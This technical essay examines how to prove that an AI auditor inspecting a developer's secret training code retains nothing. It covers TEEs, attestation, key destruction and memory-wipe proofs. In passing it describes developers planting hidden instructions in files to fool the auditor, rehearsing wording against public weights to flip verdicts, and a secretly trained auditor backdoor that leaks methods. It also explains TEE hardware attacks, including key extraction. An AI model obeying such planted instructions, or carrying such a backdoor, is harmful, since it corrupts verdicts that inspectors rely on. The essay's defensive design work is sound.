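The operator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the training data and its exact order before the inspection, so that it could not later swap in a convenient batch. If a checker could repeat the training closely enough, they could then confirm that the resulting model had no chance to learn from the inspection. This would not work for a model that the verifier wants to train on inspections, and no such proof covers a second copy of the model that the operator keeps elsewhere.

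### A promise never to train

It is much simpler to promise that the auditor's weights will not change. The parties can check this by using a standard program to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, before and after the inspection. If the two hashes match, the file is the same. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash.

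A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is a 140 GB file, and at 1 GB per second a machine can read it in under two and a half minutes. The developer can compute the expected hash itself if the weights are public, and if they are secret, the provider can publish the hash without revealing them. Comparing the hashes gives a yes or no answer, without the tolerances and statistics that make unlearning so hard to check.

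The hash has to cover everything that affects the model's answers, though. A LoRA addition stored in a separate file would not change the hash of the original weights, and neither would an update that exists only in a running server's memory. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes how a model released as a 4-bit file can keep learning without changing that file. Each stored code stands for a range of values, and the model learns by moving its working weights within those ranges. The paper presents this as an advantage because safety reviews and certificates for the file remain valid. A verifier would have to hash the working weights in memory at full precision, along with any additions, or reload the auditor from the file for every inspection.

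A matching hash is also no evidence about other models. The operator could leave the auditor unchanged and train a successor on the transcript months later in another building. But if the host really deletes the logs, caches and notes, nobody has anything left to train on. The developer would still have to trust that whoever computed the hash used the weights that read its code.

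## How would an auditor run that keeps nothing be built?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can link the hash to the weights used to read the developer's code, because one program inside it can hash, load and run the weights. The same approach works for the rest of the auditor. If the whole inspection runs inside a TEE that has no disk and shuts down afterwards, there should be no log, note or cache to delete later. This is a stateless run, which starts from a fixed, known state and leaves only its agreed output.

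### One run, step by step

In the running case, a stateless run would have eight steps.

1. The developer and the verifier sign a description of the run. It fixes the auditor model, its instructions, the number of questions and the four permitted answers. It also fixes the hash of the weights and rules out training, which keeps the developer's code out of the weights.
2. The host starts a published software image (a complete copy of the programs the machine will run) in a TEE. The image has no logging code and no notes from earlier inspections, and the machine has no disk. The auditor therefore has nowhere to leave a log or an agent memory.
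3. The TEE creates a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for it, and a private key that never leaves. The hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the hash of the image. The developer builds the image itself from the published source code and checks that the hashes match. This closes none of the four places, but it lets the developer check the software before sending anything.
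4. The developer encrypts its 400 KB of code with a key that only the TEE can recover. The host's network equipment may still log the traffic, but it logs only unreadable data.
5. The auditor reads the code. The text, the activations and the KV cache stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. The image also has to switch off crash dumps and any feature that moves the cache to a drive, so that nothing outlasts the power supply.
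6. A small fixed program checks the auditor's reply and releases it only if it is one of the four answers. Otherwise the model could include a passage of code in its reply, which would then survive in the verifier's own logs.
7. The TEE erases its keys. If the host copied the encrypted files in step 4, nobody can read the copies any more.
8. The software overwrites the memory, and the host cuts the power for long enough to clear what is left. This closes the caches and hardware memory. The next inspection starts from the published image again.

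The developer has to decide at step 3 whether to send its code, but the keys and the memory contents disappear only in steps 7 and 8. The developer therefore has to trust that the image it checked will behave as the source code specifies, and that the host will cut the power.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system along these lines for a related problem, in which a developer wants to keep its model secret and an evaluator wants to keep its test questions secret. The TEE runs the test and publishes a score. Each session starts in a new virtual machine with zeroed memory and no permanent storage. The model's weights are too large to include in the image, so they arrive after the machine starts. A program in the image hashes them, and the hardware signs that hash together with the hash of the test and the result.

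A filter that lets out one word would be too strict for an evaluator who studies a model's activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that gives evaluators useful signals without the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much they can take away.

Step 1 may be the hardest for people, because the parties have to agree on exact wording. An instruction like "Check whether the code breaks the agreement" leaves almost everything to the model. One solution is a signed plan that lists every operation in order. Each operation is either a short program, which both parties sign word for word, or an instruction to a named model. The software in the TEE runs nothing else. An open-source prototype runs such plans inside a real TEE, using models with public weights. In its example, a user submits her chat messages and an AI company may learn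 only how many concern work. The prototype is still a demonstration. Anyone can sign in as both parties and read both sides' data, and no hostile party has seriously tried to break it.

### The sealed chip

Shumailov and colleagues call their go-between a Trusted Capable Model Environment. They illustrate it with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs (whole numbers of a certain size) and outputs ("first" or "second").

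Cryptographers solved this problem long ago without AI, but their methods need an exact mathematical description of the question, and nobody can write one for "does this training code respect the agreement?" A language model can work with the question in ordinary words. However, the guarantee is weaker because it depends on how the model and its surroundings behave rather than on a proof.

Shumailov and colleagues require statelessness for two reasons: private data cannot leak from the model after the run, and the model cannot treat somebody differently because of an earlier encounter. In an audit, this second property protects the developer from suspicions the auditor formed on its last visit, but a verifier might want the auditor to keep those suspicions.

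One hypothetical design for a fully compliant auditor is a machine with an open model built into its hardware. The parties X-ray the machine and compare the images with the blueprints. Its only memory is volatile, so anyone can reset it by switching it off, and it also has a hardware procedure for erasing that memory. It sits in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and can give only a very limited reply, such as a number from 1 to 10.

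The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has considered a similar chip for controlling which models companies can run. Its paper *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* says that a manufacturer could in theory fuse a model's weights into the metal, but that the chip would probably be too inflexible for an industry that changes its models so often. An inspectorate would need far fewer chips and could use the same model for longer, but the developer would then have years to study that model and find text that misleads it.

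Today's TEEs can only partly imitate the imagined machine. According to Shumailov and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs had no mechanism to keep data in their own memory confidential or to guarantee statelessness. The operator had to physically isolate the machine and turn it off and on between runs. They call this expensive, but it would be easily manageable for an inspection.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which does not need a chip that both parties trust. The auditing environment instead relies on repeating computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. The only components both sides must trust are analogue ones that people can inspect. Repeating a computation would expose a false verdict, but a machine that secretly stored the developer's code could still give the right verdict every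 time. The design therefore depends mainly on physical monitoring to guard against retention.

### An auditor that reads code

The prototype from Rowstron, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is closer to the running case because its auditor reads source code. The design has three AI agents. The verifier's agent breaks a broad question into short ones. The auditor, which is meant to run in a TEE, answers each with one of the four permitted words, without explaining why. The inspected party's agent supplies the files through only three functions, for listing, reading and searching them.

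Before the session, the inspected party signs a list of every file's hash. The auditor stops if a file arrives with a different hash, so the inspected party cannot edit a file after seeing what the auditor is looking for. The search index stays on the inspected party's machine, so the auditor does not have to store embeddings of the code.

The auditor has no long-term memory, and Rowstron gives a reason for this unrelated to confidentiality. Any inspected party can hide instructions in its files, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. If the auditor keeps nothing, those instructions cannot affect its next inspection. They could still affect the current one, and Rowstron relies on a signed transcript to deter this. The inspected party keeps a copy of the transcript, and the verifier receives an encrypted copy that it cannot open by itself, so even a perfect run would leave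 a transcript as well as a verdict.

Rowstron tested the prototype on 21 computer science papers with public code, treating the code as if it were secret. The verifier's agent had five broad questions about each paper, such as whether the code did what the paper described. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. In each one, the auditor answered 23 to 54 short questions and made 204 to 1,046 requests to the inspected party's agent.

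The budget of about 40 questions, or 80 bits, may be too small, since seven of the 21 audits used more than 40. If a whole audit counts as one session, the longest would need a limit of 54 questions and could disclose up to 108 bits. That is still tiny compared with 400 KB of code, but developers and verifiers may argue over the limit.

The answers to factual questions were good. With the right paper, 37 of 42 answers confirmed that the code or the results matched it, and Rowstron checked the five exceptions and judged them correct. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, all 42 answers were "no".

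The other three questions concerned only the code, so a different paper should not have changed their answers, but 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the figure at under 20%, which is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. Some of these questions were matters of taste, such as whether a programmer would call the code production quality. But the answer on whether the code implemented its cryptography correctly changed in 8 of 21 cases. A developer facing sanctions would want an agreement to require more precise questions or several runs of the audit.

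One result also shows a problem with forgetting too early. The system carried nothing over from one broad question to the next. For a project called StreamBox, it first concluded that the code did not implement the paper, then that the code seemed complete. Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that Rowstron used as a check, had all the questions at once and found that the source files were empty skeletons. The auditor could avoid such contradictions by keeping its notes until the end of the session. This would add little risk for the developer, since the reset removes the notes along with everything else.

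These tests are evidence that a capable model can answer narrow questions about unfamiliar code without a person's help, but they did not demonstrate a run that keeps nothing. The processor in the test computer lacked the necessary security feature, so Rowstron emulated both the TEE and the attestation. The auditor also sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model on Google's servers. The experiment could not show what remained there afterwards, which depended on Google's terms and practices.

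### A small model inside or a capable one outside

Rowstron used a remote model because it gave better results. The design also has a local mode, in which a small model such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama runs entirely inside the TEE, so the code and activations never leave the protected memory. In remote mode, the developer supplies the account key for the model provider, so the developer's own confidentiality contract with the provider applies instead of the verifier's. This is better than using a contractor's account, but the developer still has to rely on the provider to keep the code confidential.

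Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS enclave, a type of TEE that had no GPU, and rounded the model's weights to 4 bits to fit it into memory. Their experiments give an idea of how local mode performed in 2025. The table compares this setup with the unrounded model on an ordinary, unprotected GPU. The last row applies the measured speeds to the developer's 100,000 tokens.

| | AWS enclave | Unprotected GPU |
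|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Time for the developer's code | About 15 hours | About 8 minutes |

The enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as a GPU, mostly because it ran on a CPU. An unprotected CPU with the same number of cores cost about 22 times as much as the GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with its own TEE features to bring the total overhead down to about five times. They warned that such GPUs could not yet run one model together, which would have ruled out the largest models.

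By June 2026 this had changed. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe protected runs of GLM-5.1 that used eight H200 GPUs together. At one byte per weight, the model's 744 billion parameters take up 744 GB. The eight GPUs have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so the KV cache for the developer's code should also fit.

They also explain why ordinary runs slow down by only 5 to 7%. The GPU calculates at full speed, and the delay comes from encrypting the traffic between it and the CPU. Serving software reduces that traffic by recording the CPU's sequence of instructions once and replaying it with a single instruction, instead of sending hundreds of separate instructions for every token. A 7% slowdown would lengthen Rowstron's longest audit from 85 minutes to about 91.

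Hardware is therefore no longer a good reason to use an 8-billion-parameter auditor. A developer could reasonably insist on a large model with public weights that runs entirely inside the TEE. But data can still be left over in GPU memory, and these GPUs were H200s, one of the two GPU models that Shumailov and colleagues say need physical isolation and a power cycle.

Some verifiers will still want a model whose owner keeps the weights secret, because it may find violations that the best public model misses. The owner would have to offer a protected version. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a possible design. A small loader program runs in a virtual machine separate from the rest of the server. A key server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's machine has proved which software it started. The loader then decrypts the prompt,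 passes it to the chips that run Claude and encrypts the reply.

Anthropic presented this as early research and did not promise a product. A second server in the design also handles prompts in plain text, to turn them into tokens. Not all of the chips that run Claude fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic would still have to rely on its cloud suppliers to secure the buildings and the software that separates virtual machines. An auditor would also need the memory reset from step 8. But Anthropic also had the idea that outside parties could check the loader's code and run their own key servers. This would be very useful to an inspected developer, which could withhold the key if it disliked what it found.

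### Should the auditor's weights be public?

Researchers who favour running the auditor in a TEE disagree about whether its weights should be public. Public weights let the developer examine the model and try it on harmless files before the inspection. Shumailov and colleagues think a TEE practically requires public weights, because the parties cannot fully check what the TEE runs unless they can see the model and all its software.

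But the developer can also use its copy to practice for the audit. It could reword a comment in its training code a thousand times, run the auditor on each version, and submit the one that changes the answer from "false" to "true". If the weights were secret, the developer couldn't test its wording this way beforehand.

Secret weights create a different danger, because the verifier or its supplier may have trained the model to misbehave. Suppose the model outputs "false" whenever the code contains a particular training method, even if the code is legal. The developer disputes the answer with evidence and wins, but the verifier has learned that the developer uses the method. A hash of the weights would not help, since it identifies the model without revealing what it was trained to do.

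A panel of models could reduce both risks. Five companies in five countries could each supply one, and the TEE would release only the majority answer. If a hidden comment had an independent 10% chance of fooling each model, it would fool at least three of the five less than 1% of the time. In practice the chances would not be independent, because companies train their models on much of the same text. At least three suppliers would have to cooperate to send a hidden signal through the verdict. Alternatively, the TEE could choose one of several models at random after the developer has submitted its files, so a developer who had prepared for one model would often face another.

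The panel should share one machine if possible. Schnabl and colleagues note that repeating an audit on several makers' TEEs makes the result more trustworthy, because each party can rely on the maker it prefers. But it also makes the secrets less safe, because one broken TEE is enough to leak them.

Compared with secret weights, public weights thus shift risk from the developer to the verifier. A developer mainly worried about its training method would probably choose public weights, and could add its own program to block any output outside the four answers. To address the rehearsal problem, the verifier could add a hidden-instruction detector that the developer has never seen, as long as the detector can only read the files and give a yes-or-no warning inside the TEE.

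### Services that already promise to keep nothing

Phone users already send private data to AI services under a similar promise. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists stateless computation as the first requirement. Apple must not keep a user's data after returning the answer, "including via logging or for debugging", and its staff must not be able to see the data even during processing.

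Apple has published some of the source code so that outsiders can check this. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the published code includes a program that filters the logs a server can send out, to prevent accidental disclosure. So even this service produces some logs, presumably because Apple has to know when its machines fail. An auditor that handles one inspection at a time could do without logs and start again after a fault.

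Trail of Bits reviewed the design when Apple announced it and, in *PCC* (2024), called it far better than many existing designs. It said the promise can hold if Apple uses the servers only to run models, but probably not if Apple also trains models on the data.

At first, the service ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centres. Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* describes how this changed after Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its next models on Google's Gemini. In June, Apple extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) identifies these as Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, and reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the data is never stored.

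This extension is a closer parallel to an inspection, because Apple now has to protect data on another company's machines. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) lists several precautions:

- Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the service, to which it can add entries but not alter old ones. This makes it harder for somebody to slip in a modified machine.
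- Software that an attacker could use to steal data needs attestation from at least two independent hardware makers.
- The keys are in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside data.
- The software that runs the model restarts frequently, which limits how long leftover data could survive in it.

An inspection could use the first three unchanged. The fourth is a compromise for a busy service where many users share the same running software. An auditor should instead restart for every inspection. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that when Apple announced the extension, it planned to add the full set of protections gradually during the test period.

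Google and Meta have built similar services. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on its phones, and Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Both companies say they process the data in protected hardware and do not keep it after the session.

Apple's system differs from an inspection mainly in who approves the software. An iPhone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has signed, so the user ultimately trusts Apple. A developer and a verifier from rival states have no company that both trust. They could require both sides to sign every software image, so that neither could add logging code without the other's consent.

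## What does attestation prove about deletion, and what does destroying the key add?

A software image signed by both sides protects the developer only if the host's machine loads it. Remote attestation lets the developer check this.

### How attestation works

SEV-SNP, AMD's type of TEE, protects a whole virtual machine from all other software on the same computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how such a machine shows a remote party what it has loaded. In the running case, this would take four steps.

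1. Measurement. A small security processor on the chip loads the auditor's image into memory one page at a time. After each page it computes a new hash, which also covers the hash before it:

   *h*ᵢ = SHA-384(*h*ᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

Changing a single byte, or loading two pages in a different order, changes the launch measurement. When the auditor's software starts, it creates a key pair and asks the security processor for a report. The software may add 64 bytes of its own to the report, and here it adds a hash of its public key together with a random number that the developer has just sent. The hash stops the host from substituting a key of its own, and the random number stops it from replaying an old report. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets that AMD fused into that chip and from the chip's firmware versions. AMD's certificates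 link this signing key to AMD's root key. The developer checks the signature, random number and firmware versions, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the launch measurement with that of its own build of the published code. If everything matches, the developer encrypts its code with the auditor's public key.

The measurement leaves out anything the machine loads after starting, such as the model's weights, which need their own hash.

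### From loading a program to deleting the data

An attestation report shows that a genuine chip had loaded a particular program when it signed the report. The developer's code has not arrived by then, so there is nothing to delete. Whether the code is deleted later depends on how the program behaves, but a measurement, as Asad and colleagues put it, "is identity, not behavior".

Deletion also depends on the host, because SEV-SNP does not guarantee that a virtual machine keeps running. The host could stop the auditor after it has read the code but before it has overwritten anything.

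The auditor's software could ask for a second report after erasing its memory and use the 64 bytes to state that it has done so. The developer would then know that the program it checked had reached that step. This is better evidence than the first report alone, but it covers only the memory the program controls. If somebody had already copied the data through a hardware flaw, the program would still erase its own copy and report this correctly, so the chip's signature cannot rule out copies on other machines.

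Even this limited conclusion assumes, among other things, that the published code works as it appears to. It may not, because a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program) may remove an instruction to overwrite memory as useless if the program never reads that memory again. The developer's own build would contain the same fault and produce the same measurement, so the comparison would succeed even though the data that should have been erased was still in memory.

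The software and the chip must also have no flaw that the host can exploit. SEV-SNP does not fully prevent leaks through hardware that the protected machine shares with the host, such as caches, and the host can see how long operations take. With TDX, Intel's equivalent, the host also shares physical hardware with the protected machine (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026).

Attestation also depends on the chip maker being honest and careful, because anyone who controlled AMD's root key could certify a signing key that doesn't belong to a real chip. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as replacing trust in many parties with trust in one.

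The last premise is that nobody tampers with the hardware. Cloud customers normally trust the company that houses the machine not to tamper with it, and use the TEE to protect themselves from the company's software. In an inspection, the developer may fear the party that houses the machine more than anyone else.

### What destroying the key adds

When the TEE erases its key at the end of a stateless run, every encrypted copy the host has made becomes unreadable at once, including copies the developer doesn't know about. Erasing a 32-byte key is much easier than finding every copy of a 400 KB file. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 10 trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key, the shortest length experts normally recommend.

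NIST, the US standards agency, calls this method cryptographic erase and covers it in SP 800-88, its guideline on erasing storage media. The current edition, Revision 2 (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. According to NIST, it expands the types of keys that may be used, adds guidance on erasing them, and clarifies when keys held outside the device may be acceptable. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, lists the main conditions as encryption with a strength of at least 128 bits that covers all the sensitive data. Any keys that protect or generate the main one must also be erased, and backups of the key may make the method unsuitable.

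NIST's July 2025 draft explains that destroying the key suits modern drives because a solid-state drive may keep old data in spare cells that ordinary write commands cannot reach. If the drive encrypted everything before storing it, the data in those cells is unreadable without the key. The draft also notes that destroying the key leaves the stored data unchanged. The drive therefore looks the same before and after, and an inspector can only check how the key was handled.

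In the running case, the key that opens the files should exist only inside the TEE and on the developer's own machine, and must never reach the host's disks, a crash dump or a backup service. Although the developer already has the code, it should erase its copy of the key too, because a thief who stole that copy could read the host's leftover files.

SEV-SNP also encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a random key that the chip creates for that machine and never releases in readable form. This partly makes up for a deletion step that never ran. If the host stops the auditor before it has overwritten anything, the memory modules contain only encrypted data, which nobody can read once the chip has discarded the key.

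Destroying a key doesn't affect data that someone already has in readable form. The code and everything the model computes from it exist unencrypted inside the processor during the run. A host that copied the key earlier can still decrypt its files. If the auditor forwards the code to a model on another company's servers, as Rowstron's prototype did, erasing the TEE's key doesn't affect that company's copy.

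The encryption also has to stay secure for as long as the secret matters. The developer and the TEE would normally agree on a key using public-key cryptography, and a large quantum computer could break the older kinds. A state could record the traffic today and decrypt it once it has such a computer. NIST published a standard for quantum-resistant key exchange in 2024, so the parties could require that standard in the signed description of the run.

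### Attacks on the hardware

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can cheaply tamper with a TEE's memory by inserting an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

The Battering RAM attack used an interposer that, according to KU Leuven, cost less than €50 and required only limited access to a server's motherboard. The interposer made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker could reach protected data through the unprotected address. Intel acknowledges that this let the researchers freely read and change memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE.

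In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on newer servers with DDR5 memory. For under $1,000, they built an interposer to watch a server's memory traffic, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The interposer only watched the traffic, which was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted value, so the researchers could tell when two values matched.

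This was enough to steal a signing key. To make a signature, the software picks a secret number *k*. It writes a table of precomputed values to memory and then reads back entries chosen by successive bits of *k*. By matching each read to an entry in the table, the researchers recovered *k*. In ECDSA, a common signature method, a signature on a message with hash *h* consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

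*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r* × *d*) mod *n*

Here *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Anyone who knows *k* can solve for *d*:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) × *r*⁻¹ mod *n*

Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date, after watching only one signing operation. With it, they could sign false reports for programs running without any protection. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine, even though a newer feature hid the encrypted memory from the host's software.

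With such a key, a dishonest host could create the encryption key pair on an ordinary computer and sign a false report with the expected measurement, without breaking into the auditor. The report would pass the developer's checks, and the developer would then encrypt its code with a public key whose private key the host already holds.

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel maintains in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigation, both for attacks that redirect memory addresses (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*) and for TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that a software update could not change the memory encryption on existing processors. Intel's earlier SGX chips for personal computers varied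 the encryption with every write, but Intel dropped this in the server versions to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that needs no physical access. Software running on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, called Milan, can extract the secret from which a chip derives its signing keys. The attacker first takes control of the security processor through a flaw in its outdated firmware. The signing key depends on the firmware version, so a report from an outdated machine should reveal that it is outdated. But an attacker who has the secret can calculate the key for any version and make the machine appear up to date. A developer can avoid this attack by refusing Milan processors, since the report identifies the processor model.

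### When the machine's owner is a state

These attacks matter less in a guarded commercial data centre, where an outsider would struggle to open a server. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate containing the chip's unique number. The customer compares this number with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about 5 milliseconds. This would stop an attacker from passing off a machine at home as one in a trusted data centre, even with an attestation key stolen from the home machine.

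Sakurai's design assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the certified machines. If the host is a rival state, the certificate only confirms that the machine is held by the party the developer distrusts.

A state can also tamper long before the inspection. It could extract a machine's attestation key in a laboratory, remove the interposer and return the machine to its rack. A search during the inspection would find nothing, but the state could forge reports until a firmware update changed the key. The equipment would cost about $1,000, which is little compared with a method worth $1 billion. Even the older estimate of $170,000 would hardly deter a government.

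Moving the machine to the developer's premises would protect the code but also give the developer a chance to steal the attestation key and forge a favourable verdict. The two sides could instead buy the machine together, record its chip number and guard it jointly from delivery onwards. Sakurai's certificate would then be useful again, because both sides could sign it.

Joint guards do not solve the problem of trusting the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, and a Chinese developer might suspect that the US government could compel one of them to certify a false key. An American developer would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

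Attestation is still worth having in these conditions because it protects the code from careless staff, other users of the data centre and outsiders who break into the host's software. It also forces a dishonest state to plan an attack instead of reading a log. But a developer that fears a deliberate operation by the host's government should not treat a valid report as proof that the code is safe.

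### Memory on the GPU

Most of the auditor's working data, including the KV cache, would be on the GPU. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues claimed that NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs neither keep such data confidential nor guarantee statelessness.

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and relies on access controls to keep other software out. NVIDIA justifies this on the grounds that the memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer, a device that reads the traffic between them. This makes low-cost attacks much harder, but a state laboratory may be able to open the package. Destroying a key would not stop such a laboratory from reading the data, because the data in that memory was never encrypted.

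The claim about statelessness may be too strong. According to NVIDIA's 2023 description of the H100, which Shumailov and colleagues cite, the firmware clears the GPU's memory when the host resets the GPU between customers. The developer would still have to rely on the host to trigger the reset and on NVIDIA's firmware to clear everything.

It is less clear how far newer GPUs have solved these problems. NVIDIA advertises encrypted links between its Blackwell GPUs, the generation Apple uses in Google's data centres. These links protect data moving between GPUs, but do not by themselves encrypt the data stored in each GPU or clear it afterwards. An inspection should therefore keep the power cycle, which takes only a few minutes.

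GPU attestation has its own weakness. Because they had already broken the Intel processor's attestation, Chuang and colleagues were able to present a report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own while running the work without protection. Even perfect memory protection on that GPU would not help a developer whose code never reached it.

### What would count as deletion?

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) gives an exact cryptographic definition of deletion. It compares a real world, in which a person sends data to a collector and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, in which that person never sends anything. Deletion succeeds if nobody can tell the two worlds apart afterwards by examining the collector's entire state together with everything that other people have seen.

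More precisely, let *R* be that combined record in the real world and *I* the same record in the ideal one. For every test *D* that answers 1 or 0,

|Pr[*D*(*R*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*I*) = 1]| ≤ ε

where ε is so small that it makes no practical difference. In the strictest version, the test may use unlimited computing power.

The record includes what others have seen, so a collector that sells the data and then wipes its disks does not meet the definition. Garg and colleagues define a conditional version for collectors that pass data on for processing. It holds only if the recipients also delete the data properly. An auditor that uses a remote model could meet only this conditional version.

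No useful inspection can meet the original definition as a whole, because the verifier keeps a verdict that would not exist if the developer had sent nothing. It is fairer to compare the inspection with a case where the developer sent the agreed answers but no code. The table applies this comparison to each part of the run.

| Part of the run | Could it look as if the code had never arrived? | What this depends on |
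|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, exactly | Nobody trains the model |
| Auditor's software and notes | Yes, exactly | The next run starts from the published image |
| Text, activations and KV cache | Yes | The memory loses all its contents, and nobody copied them earlier |
| Encrypted files the host copied | Only in a weaker sense | Nobody has the key or can break the encryption |
| Host's records of traffic and timing | Only if every inspection produces the same pattern | Fixed message sizes and a constant delay |
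| Verdict | Yes, because both worlds contain it | The filter releases nothing except the agreed answers |
| Signed transcript | No, if it contains passages of code | The parties leave the code out, or accept the exception |

The encrypted files fail the strict test because an observer with unlimited computing power could try every possible key. Almost certainly, only one would turn 400 KB of apparent noise into working code, so the files still contain the information, while overwritten memory does not. Destroying the key meets only a weaker standard, in which the observer has realistic computing power and the ideal world contains a meaningless encrypted file of the same length. That is probably enough to protect a training method that will be out of date in ten years.

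The developer cannot run the test itself because that would require seeing everything the host holds, and the host decides which machines and disks to show.

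## Can a whole machine be shown to have been wiped?

A developer can use a computer's limited memory to test a host it does not trust. If the developer makes the auditor's machine fill its whole memory with data the developer chose, the training code no longer fits. In a protocol based on this idea, called a proof of secure erasure, the developer then asks for pieces of the data to confirm that the machine has stored it. The test does not rely on a signature from the chip maker, so a stolen attestation key would not help a dishonest host.

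### How the proof works

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol by Perito and Tsudik, who wanted to clear malicious software from small, cheap devices before updating them. The challenger sends a random string as long as the device's memory, and the device returns a keyed hash of it. The key is the last part of the string, so the device cannot start computing the hash until it has received and stored the rest.

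A device could cheat by forwarding the string to a bigger machine. For years, designers assumed that nobody could communicate with the device during the test, but enforcing this might require a radio jammer or a metal enclosure. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a series of short, timed questions. The challenger picks a memory location at random, and the device returns its contents. A late answer counts as a failure, and the time limit is too short for a distant helper to receive the question and send back the answer.

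Suppose a cheater keeps a fraction *f* of the memory for something else. Each question then has a chance of about *f* of hitting a location whose contents the cheater lacks, so the chance of passing *r* questions is about

(1 − *f*)^*r*

If a device has 100 KB of memory and hides 6 KB of malicious software, 112 questions reduce its chance of passing to one in a thousand.

Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the tiny computers inside household devices. Erasing 8 KB and proving it took between 1.3 and 29.7 seconds, depending on the protocol. Three of the protocols use timed questions. For these, the researchers asked 71 questions, enough to show that the device had erased 90% of the memory, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error. Showing that it had erased 99% would have taken hundreds of questions.

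### Labels that are slow to recompute

Sending a string as long as the memory takes a long time on a large system, so Bursuc and colleagues also designed versions in which the challenger sends only a short random seed. The device uses it to compute a long list of values called labels. Each label belongs to one node of a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. If nodes *v*₁ to *v*ₖ have links into node *v*, its label is

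*ℓ*(*v*) = *h*(*v*, *ℓ*(*v*₁), …, *ℓ*(*v*ₖ))

where *h* is a hash function that depends on the seed. The device therefore has to compute the earlier labels before it can compute *ℓ*(*v*).

The shape of the graph matters because a cheater can throw labels away and recompute them when asked. If the graph were a chain, a cheater could store every hundredth label, free 99% of the memory and rebuild any missing label with at most 99 hashes, too quickly for the challenger to notice the delay.

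Bursuc and colleagues use a "depth-robust" graph to prevent this. Suppose the device should store *m* labels but stores only *s*, choosing whichever labels in the graph help it most. At least *m* − *s* of the required labels then still depend on an unbroken path of γ or more missing labels, which the cheater must compute one after another. If *q* is the number of hashes a cheater can compute before the deadline, the test requires

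*q* < γ

The graph is recursive. It joins two copies of a smaller graph through a network with so many separate paths that removing a few nodes cannot cut the network's inputs off from its outputs. A graph with 2ⁿ required labels has γ = 2ⁿ, but its total number of nodes grows in proportion to 2ⁿ × *n*². Most of the labels are temporary, and the device overwrites them as it goes. The device needs very little extra working space, which matters because it cannot wipe the space it is working in.

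### Amodo Design's experiments

The engineering company Amodo Design has tried to scale this method up from household devices to AI servers. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey explains that the temporary labels account for most of the computation. Filling 130 GiB of memory takes about 4.4 billion labels of 32 bytes each, but a single graph of that size requires 9.1 trillion hashes, or about 2,084 for each label kept. Amodo's server processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so the job would take about 61 hours.

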